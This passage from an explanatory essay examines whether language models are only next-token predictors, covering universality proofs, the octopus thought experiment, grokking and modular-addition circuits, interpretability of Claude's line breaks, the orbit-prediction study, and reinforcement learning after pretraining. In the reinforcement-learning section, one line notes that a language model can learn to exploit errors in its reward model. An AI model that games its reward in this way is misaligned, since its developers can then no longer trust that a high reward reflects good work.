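- The answer is 1 if $a + b - 2c - 0.5$ is above zero.

When both bits are 1, $c$ is also 1 and the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer is 0. The other three cases also give the correct answer. Each step is a weighted sum, but choosing a definite token between the steps makes the whole calculation non-linear.

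Any computer program can be broken into steps like these. Malach (2023) used this fact in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* to prove that, for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor will efficiently learn to approximate it closely. The predictor can write intermediate tokens before the answer, and the number it needs grows only polynomially with the program's running time.

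Malach also tested the idea by training a small network without attention on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, with the long multiplication written out. On pairs it hadn't seen, it got 96.9% of the products exactly right. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in another group's test.

The theorem rules out the broad claim that nothing trained to predict the next token could learn to reason, calculate or plan, provided that a computer program can do these things at all. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the training text contains the intermediate steps, and Malach warns that such text may be hard or impossible to get. In his proof, the dataset comes from a machine that already calculates the function, so someone who wanted to teach a predictor to reverse hashes this way would first need a method for reversing them. Ordinary writing often gives a conclusion without the working,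 and a list of hashes contains no working at all.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its *length complexity*. He studied the task of finding whether a hidden subset of $n$ bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Without intermediate tokens, methods based on gradient descent can need about $2^n$ steps to learn it. A linear predictor trained on the right intermediate tokens learns it efficiently, and the number of those tokens grows only with the logarithm of $n$. So a predictor can learn far more from a dataset that includes the right intermediate tokens than from one that has only the same questions and answers.

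### How far training gets

Real training stops well short of the minimum possible loss. A network has limited parameters, training text and computing time, and gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the best parameter values. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that an argument about near-perfect prediction gives no reason to think a network of realistic size will ever predict that well.

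Another reader described a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. A player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random still wins a third of the games. We can infer almost nothing about that player's ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

Predicting text is different, because a model can improve gradually. But the average loss can hide exactly the improvements that matter. Suppose that one token in 10,000 can be predicted well only by making an inference, and that a model which learns to make it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 2.303 to 0.105. The fall in the mean loss is

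$$\frac{2.303 - 0.105}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats}.$$

By comparison, if the model raised the probability of the right token from 0.50 to 0.51 on one token in twenty, perhaps by predicting commas slightly better, the mean loss would fall by about 0.001 nats, more than four times as much.

Rare inferences still affect training. A trillion tokens of text would contain a hundred million of them, and each one has a large effect on the parameters as long as the model gets it badly wrong. A method of reasoning that helps with many kinds of token lowers the loss on all of them. But the calculation does show that two models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. *Beyond Autoregression* cites studies in which some tokens were much harder to learn than others during pretraining. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, note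 that researchers can predict the loss quite well from the size of the model and the amount of data, but that it is hard to infer from the loss how the model will do on tests of reasoning.

Cao and Vempala do prove a guarantee for models that fall short of the minimum. Imagine a checker, a small program that looks at a window of $k$ tokens and flags faults such as a wrong step in a sum. Suppose it flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin $\alpha$. Someone could then use the checker to build a slightly larger model that is less likely to write text with those faults, and its loss would be lower by at least

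$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}.$$

So if no slightly larger model has a loss lower by that much, no such checker exists. Nobody has to find a checker or know what it would look for. If a small program can check arithmetic or logical derivations, minimising next-token loss is enough to produce a model whose derivations pass nearly as often as those in the training text.

The conditions are hard to meet. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a window of 100 tokens, the formula gives 0.000025 nats, far less than the effect of the rare inference. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of each size, and it covers recurrent networks, an older type than those in today's chatbots. The resulting network's running time may also grow exponentially with the length of the window, which Cao and Vempala think is unavoidable for tasks like factoring. The margin is also an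 average, so a model could fail every time at something that comes up in one window in a hundred and still stay within a margin of 10 points.

The training objective therefore sets no upper limit on a model's ability, but it doesn't guarantee any particular ability either. Being trained to predict human text doesn't prevent a model from surpassing the people who wrote it, and a real model won't necessarily learn to do everything a perfect predictor could.

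### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue for a limit that better prediction couldn't remove. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which is about something outside language. A system trained only to predict strings is given only form. In their view, form doesn't contain enough information for anyone to learn that relation, so such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

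"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It copes with small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends back the sort of praise that B used to give. When a bear then attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help.

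Bender and Koller use the story to argue that the octopus doesn't learn meaning and that, without it, the octopus's messages will eventually become less useful than B's. They sent the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better, but this isn't a clean test of the argument. Developers have also trained chatbots on more than prediction, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data includes more than form.

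The claim about usefulness is hard to reconcile with perfect prediction. If the octopus had the true probabilities of B's replies in every situation, its advice about the bear would be as good as B's. So Bender and Koller need to show that training on form can't bring a predictor close to those probabilities in new situations. They argue that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning could only memorise, but the small adding network correctly answered a sum that wasn't in its training data without having learned what numbers are for.

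Bender and Koller's critics reply that text carries much information about the world because its writers live in the world. In the position paper *Large Language Models*, Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out that people use language to describe objects and explain processes, so a model may recover some of that knowledge. Gomes and Shyam add that people learn much of what they know without direct contact, by building on earlier knowledge.

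For example, suppose a text gives some of the distances between fifty cities. There are 1,225 pairs of cities, but a map needs only 100 numbers, two for each city. A predictor that learned something like a map just from the text could give the right distance for pairs the text never mentioned. But distances alone can't show whether the map or its mirror image is correct. More generally, even a perfect predictor can't distinguish between two possible worlds that would produce the same text.

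Two of Bender and Koller's other thought experiments concern this gap. In one, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on photographs with no captions. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair and say that this is their point, because the training never connected the word "dog" to any picture. In the other, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub and then has to work out what a program outputs. They concede more here, because real code includes tests that state what a program should return for a given input. They count these tests as partial grounding, meaning a connection between language and something outside it, but think a model could use them only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That condition is doubtful, since predicting the stated results lowers a model's loss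 whether or not its developers have done so.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to meaning. In a blog post on their article *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people's words, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. They think later training for accurate answers can meet the second condition. They are more tentative about whether prediction alone can meet it, and find this most plausible in restricted domains such as board games. They also say that a state can have content in this sense without the system understanding language. In a comment under the post, Wolfgang Stegemann rejects the whole approach. He says a thermometer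 correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more elaborate causes won't change this.

Someone can agree with Stegemann about meaning and still expect the octopus to give good advice. When A reads "sharpen the longest stick and brace it against a rock", she is the one who connects the words to the stick and the rock. Bender and Koller emphasize that A alone gives the octopus's messages their meaning. But she would do the same for a message from B, and to fight off the bear she only needs to receive the right words. Whether the octopus would send them depends on how much it could learn about sticks, rocks and bears from what other people had written about them. It probably couldn't learn much from hearing two islanders chat, but it might learn a good deal from reading a library.

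## How different algorithms can meet the same objective

Bender and Koller assumed that a predictor without meaning could only memorise its replies. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### A machine that looks everything up

Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with the exchange so far and prints the next line. A judge who saw only the replies would think a sensible person wrote them. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He was arguing against the view that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent.

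A language model could in principle work the same way. It could be a table with a row for every possible text, where each row contains the true probabilities of the next token. This table would reach the lowest possible loss without making any inferences, so the training objective doesn't rule it out.

Its size does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts only 20 tokens long, the table needs

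$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

rows, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those rows would be for gibberish, so suppose that only ten tokens are plausible at each position. That still leaves $10^{20}$ rows. A training text of ten trillion tokens has at most $10^{13}$ passages of that length, enough to fill one row in ten million. Users also type texts far longer than 20 tokens. For nearly all of them a model has no stored row, and it must get its probabilities some other way.

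A program could still use a simpler lookup table, such as one that stores what tends to follow each pair of tokens, and ignore everything earlier in the text. That table would need only 2.5 billion rows. Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether they work this way, and have made the most progress with very small ones.

### From memorising to adding

The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) to add modulo 113, where the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the next token, which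 is the answer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon memorised the answers to every training pair but did badly on the others. Training continued on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes the accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), they noticed it by accident when someone went on holiday and left a network training.

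The network changed with more training even though it already had all its training answers right. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The general method works with smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay gradually favours it. Their networks never switched to the general method without weight decay or a similar penalty, although they cite another group who argue that this can happen without one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the network as a mixture of a memorising part and a generalising part, and hypothesises that nothing else in it matters much to the loss.

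The sudden jump in accuracy came from a gradual change inside the network. After Nanda and colleagues had worked out the general method, they went back to earlier versions of the network and deleted that method's contribution to the output. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen ones, but deleting the general method did more and more damage to the training answers because the network was coming to depend on it. The memorised part then faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and the accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only at that stage.

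For about 8,000 passes, one algorithm was replacing another while the loss hardly changed. Both algorithms met the prediction objective on the training pairs, but the penalty on large parameters favoured the new one.

### Adding on a circle

The general method places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds them by rotation. The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency $k$, moving from one number to the next means turning through $k/113$ of a full circle. If we write $w = 2\pi k/113$, the steps are:

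1. The network turns $a$ into the pair $\cos(wa), \sin(wa)$, which gives its position on the circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The middle layers combine the two positions into the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The last layer gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is in the same position as the sum.
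4. The network adds up the scores from all the circles.

We can work out 100 + 50 on the circle with frequency 14, where each step turns through about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. As cosines and sines, these positions are (−0.768, 0.640) and (0.341, 0.940). The position of the sum is then

$$\cos: (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.86$$
$$\sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) \approx -0.50$$

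which is the point at 210.3°. That is where 37 sits, so 37 gets a score of 1.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because 45 is only 3.2° away from 37 on this circle and scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely used five frequencies. If we weight them equally, the scores for 37 and two of its rivals are:

| Frequency | Score of 37 | Score of 45 | Score of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
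| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which tie because they are equally far from 37. The right answer scores well above both.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether a network actually uses the pattern of sines and cosines found inside it. Five cosine waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. Replacing the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the network's accuracy.

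In another test, they removed only the signals that carry the sines and cosines of the sum from the middle layer to the output. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is among the most complete explanations of a trained network. It took a lot of work by hand, even though the network was tiny and had a single task.

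### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that added modulo 59 and found that a small change to the network could lead to a different method. A network with ordinary attention appeared to use the method described above, which they named the Clock. Another network, whose attention they fixed to give all tokens the same weight, used a method they named the Pizza.

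A twelve-hour clock face shows how the Pizza algorithm works. The network finds the point halfway between two numbers instead of adding their angles. The pairs 3 and 5, and 2 and 6, both add up to 8, and their midpoints lie in the direction of 4. On the clock, 9 and 11 also add up to 8, since 20 − 12 = 8, but their midpoint lies in the direction of 10, directly opposite 4. All pairs that add up to 8 have midpoints on the line through 4 and 10, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle.

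The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The formulas for the scores show the difference:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$
$$\text{Pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \, \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite points on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. When they cut the fixed-attention network down to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.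 The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

The Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers produce easily. Zhong and colleagues kept the training data and objective the same while varying the strength of attention between the two extremes, and found a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other.

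Zhong and colleagues also found that only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or twisted curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of those networks for later.

### One scheme or several

Later researchers have questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as two versions of a single scheme that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, as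 frequency 14 did with 37, 45 and 53. Combining a few frequencies makes one answer stand out clearly. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin between that answer and the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that trained networks don't use the Clock at all. They compared hundreds of networks and examined the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement of midpoints as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

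Researchers still describe the results differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits the 2025 work with unifying all the known addition algorithms, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still says that the transformer uses the Clock.

This disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to a standard search method that programmers can write in several ways, and on that view the Clock and the Pizza differ only in their details. If McCracken and colleagues are right, this pair is weaker evidence than it first seemed that one objective can lead to unrelated general methods. But the memorising network and the adding network use different algorithms however they are described, and both were trained with the same objective and data. The shared scheme is also nothing like recalling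 which token usually came next.

Large language models may add in yet another way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* reports a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta. The study found that the model uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, rather than a separate circle for each.

### How Claude decides where a line ends

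Researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's commercial models predicts line breaks in documents where every line breaks before a fixed width. A line break is a token, so predicting when the next one will come is literally next-token prediction.

Suppose the lines have at most 40 characters, the current line has 35, and the next word is "therefore". The word and the space before it take up ten characters, so the line has to break first. To predict the break, a model needs the number of characters so far, the width of the lines in this document, and the length of a word that hasn't appeared yet. None of these is written in the text, and the model receives tokens of varying length rather than individual characters.

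Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains the researchers' findings for lay readers. Claude represents the position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six-dimensional space. It then rotates such curves in a way that amounts to comparing the numbers they represent, such as the characters used so far and the width of the line. The article suggests that six dimensions are a compromise between giving each possible position its own dimension, which would take about a hundred, and using a single number that rises along the line, which would be too imprecise and hard to compare with the width.

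In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), the researchers report testing this account by altering the model's internal states and observing the effect on its predictions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. A wrong account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to pass both tests.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that next-token prediction created this system, but that the system can represent and manipulate data in any number of ways. This is clearly right for line breaks, but line-breaking follows an exact rule, and training text contains a vast number of examples of it. For a task such as judging whether an argument is sound, Claude might have a much less orderly method, or a mix of several.

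### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very well without having learned the principle that people would expect it to need. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines this using planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force and motion that also apply to much else. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

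Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token in these sequences. In solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

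The next step was to train the model a little further on a new task. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the model had worked out orbits from masses, distances and velocities, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

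They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force is proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, distances and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

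A broader test used 100 small invented datasets, each based on a simple function of those quantities. After training on one of these datasets, the orbit model often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

The force test calls for some caution. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, so the recorded positions contain almost no information about it. Even a perfect predictor of orbits would have trouble working out the size of the force in an unfamiliar solar system. This can't fully explain the model's results, though, because three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether, and the model had the positions it needed to calculate distance.

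Another objection is that the method measures how a network behaves after further training, not what it represented beforehand. Other researchers have examined networks trained on records of the board game Othello and read the state of the board directly from their internal values. Vafa and colleagues answer that a researcher may be able to read several descriptions of the board from the same network, which doesn't show which one the network uses.

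Their own Othello results support the worry. A transformer trained on the moves of millions of games nearly always predicted a legal move. They then gave it new tasks that depended only on the position of the pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seem to have represented only as much of the board as was necessary to predict the next move.

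The type of network also made a difference. In a simpler task, networks learned from records of moves left and right along a line of five positions. All of them predicted legal moves every time, but on the same two tests the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Vafa and colleagues also cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

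### Evidence that can tell algorithms apart

In these cases, models reached a low loss using a memorised list, a general method of addition, or rules of thumb for orbits. We therefore can't conclude from a low loss that a model's processing is shallow or that the model has learned how the world works.

Looking inside a network helps, but a researcher can find structure there that has little effect on its answers. In the network that added modulo 113, the numbers formed circles at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. The Pizza network had three extra circles that seemed suited to its difficult cases, the pairs of nearly opposite numbers. Yet it got 99.7% of sums right without the extra circles, and only 16.7% when it had nothing else to use. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles had mattered earlier in training and were left over. A researcher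 who hadn't tested the network with circles removed would probably have thought it relied on the extra ones for the difficult cases.

Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs is the other good source of evidence, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The inputs have to differ from the training data in the right way. New solar systems from the same simulator didn't reveal the orbit model's weakness, but a new question about the same solar systems did. This is hardly a problem in modular addition, because researchers can test all 12,769 possible inputs. Finding unfamiliar inputs for a language model is much harder, because a question that looks new to the person asking it may have appeared, with its answer, somewhere in trillions of words of training text.

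## Whether current systems are still trained only to predict

Most of the networks in these experiments learned only by prediction. Companies train the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini further, so the slogan describes only part of how those models were trained.

The journalist Kelsey Piper makes this objection in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She was responding to Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, who had written that language models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper installed GPT-2 as a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history. It was trained to continue documents, and the text after a question in a document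 is often not an answer.

GPT-2 is a weak model, as Piper admits, so its bad answer reveals little about what prediction can achieve. But the answer does show why companies keep training their models after pretraining.

### Learning from chosen answers

Post-training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect instructions with good answers and train the network to predict those answers token by token. The cross-entropy loss is the same as in pretraining, but the model now learns from selected answers instead of whatever people happened to write. In *distillation*, a stronger model writes the answers.

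This is still next-token prediction. If post-training ended here, the slogan would remain true as a description of training.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training program gives each one a number, the *reward*. The reward can come from human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

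$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's numbers for the two answers. A lead of one point means a 73% chance. The reward model can then judge millions of new answers without any raters.

For some tasks, a short program can replace the reward model. It can check the answer to a sum against the known result, or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them. They require almost no resources and always give the same result for the same answer, whereas a reward model is an approximation whose errors the language model can learn to exploit. But no program can check whether advice about a difficult conversation was helpful, so developers still need reward models.

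With either kind of reward, training tries to raise the average reward of the answers that the model writes. The basic method is the *policy-gradient rule*. For an output $y$ that the model wrote in reply to a prompt $x$, the training program changes the parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to the whole output, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the slopes with respect to all the parameters. The rule makes an output more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if its reward is below it.

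The rule follows from the slope of the average reward. Because the slope of $\ln \pi$ is the slope of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so the program can estimate it by sampling some of them. Subtracting a fixed baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

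### A sum with two solutions

Suppose that the prompt is 17 + 25 and the model writes two solutions:

- "7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1. 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The answer is 42."
- "7 + 5 = 12, write 2. 1 + 2 = 3. The answer is 32."

The program checks only the final number, and gives the right solution a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of 0. The baseline is 0.5, so the first reward is 0.5 above it and the second is 0.5 below.

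To keep the arithmetic short, we can pretend that the model could write only these two solutions, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and that each has one adjustable score that goes into a softmax. Raising the right solution's score increases the logarithm of its own probability at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and changes the logarithm of the wrong solution's probability at a rate of −0.2. The rule therefore changes the right solution's score by

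$$0.5 \times 0.8 + (-0.5) \times (-0.2) = 0.5$$

and the wrong solution's score by −0.5. After another softmax, the probability of the right solution has risen from 0.2 to about 0.40.

Nobody wrote either solution as a target for the model, and the checker needed only the number 42. If the pretraining text had contained the second solution, the prediction objective would have made the mistake in it more probable.

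The two objectives also have different best possible results. If pupils write 54 for 7 × 8 one time in ten, a perfect predictor of their answers gives 54 a probability of 0.1. A model trained with a reward for writing 56 does best by writing 56 every time, however often pupils get it wrong.

Under this rule, the parameters don't change if every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, because each reward equals the baseline. The model can't learn from that problem this way until it samples a correct solution.

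### Layers on a predictor

A reader commented under Piper's article that Harper was correct. The reader argued that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all of a model's information comes from the base model.

After reinforcement learning, a model still outputs probabilities for one token at a time, but it is no longer trained only to predict. The 0.40 in the example doesn't estimate how often people write that solution. *If Anyone Builds It* says such outputs have a quality of "steering" as well as prediction. ChatGPT might be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, but still finish the joke differently because later training discouraged swearing.

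The reader's point about the base model has a mathematical version. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's probabilities move away from those of the base model, as in the objective that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, set out. The ideal result of training with that penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r}$$

where $q$ is the base model's probability and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If $\beta$ is 3, every correct solution gains a factor of about 20 over every wrong one, and the right solution to the sum goes from 0.2 to 0.83. A correct solution with a base probability of one in a billion would remain extremely rare. In this ideal case, the finished model really is the old predictor with a preference for high rewards.

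In practice, some developers leave out the penalty, and training on one problem changes parameters that the model also uses on others. Researchers can therefore find out how far a model has moved from its base only by measuring it.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, write that it is now often factually incorrect to describe models as trained only to predict the next token, but that the "vast majority of data and compute" still goes into pretraining. That balance may have changed since mid-2025. How computing is divided between stages is some guide to how well the description still fits, but it can't settle the argument, because a relatively short stage of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

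Astral Codex Ten compares next-token training to evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce, though someone doing a sum isn't thinking about children. Hussain and colleagues make the same comparison when they call humans "just next-child producers". The analogy is a good reply to the assumption that a simple objective must produce a simple system. But it doesn't show that next-token training has produced a sophisticated system, and Hussain and colleagues allow that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text.

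### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Piper claims that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see in AI comes from the work done after pretraining, while her critic thinks almost all of it comes from the base model. Researchers have tested a narrower version of this disagreement by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred usually looks as if it can't solve it, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

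Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this method on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested it on 821 others. GRPO is a common form of the policy-gradient rule that also divides each result by the spread of the rewards.

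| Steps of reinforcement learning | Average success on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the number of problems it could solve at all went down. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 with repeated attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

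A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably but doesn't give it new ones.

They did find that distillation could extend what a model can solve. Distillation trains a model to predict the next token of a stronger model's answers, so a method based on prediction did more to add abilities than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the same model on the same data, once with reinforcement learning and once by imitation. On the Minerva mathematics test, the reinforcement learning version scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%), but the imitation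 version scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%). Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that prediction is what holds models back.

One possible explanation is that the reinforcement learning was too brief. The developers of ProRL, a method that uses much longer reinforcement learning, reported that their model could solve problems that its base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, later tested two released ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version had a 96% success rate on one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model. But the base model also solved every question when it had 2,048 attempts.

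The newest results are similar. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with the models they started from, which already wrote long chains of thought. Such a model can fail a problem by running out of tokens before it answers. Yang therefore divided each improvement into three parts: finishing in time, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times without a correct answer. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of those successes.

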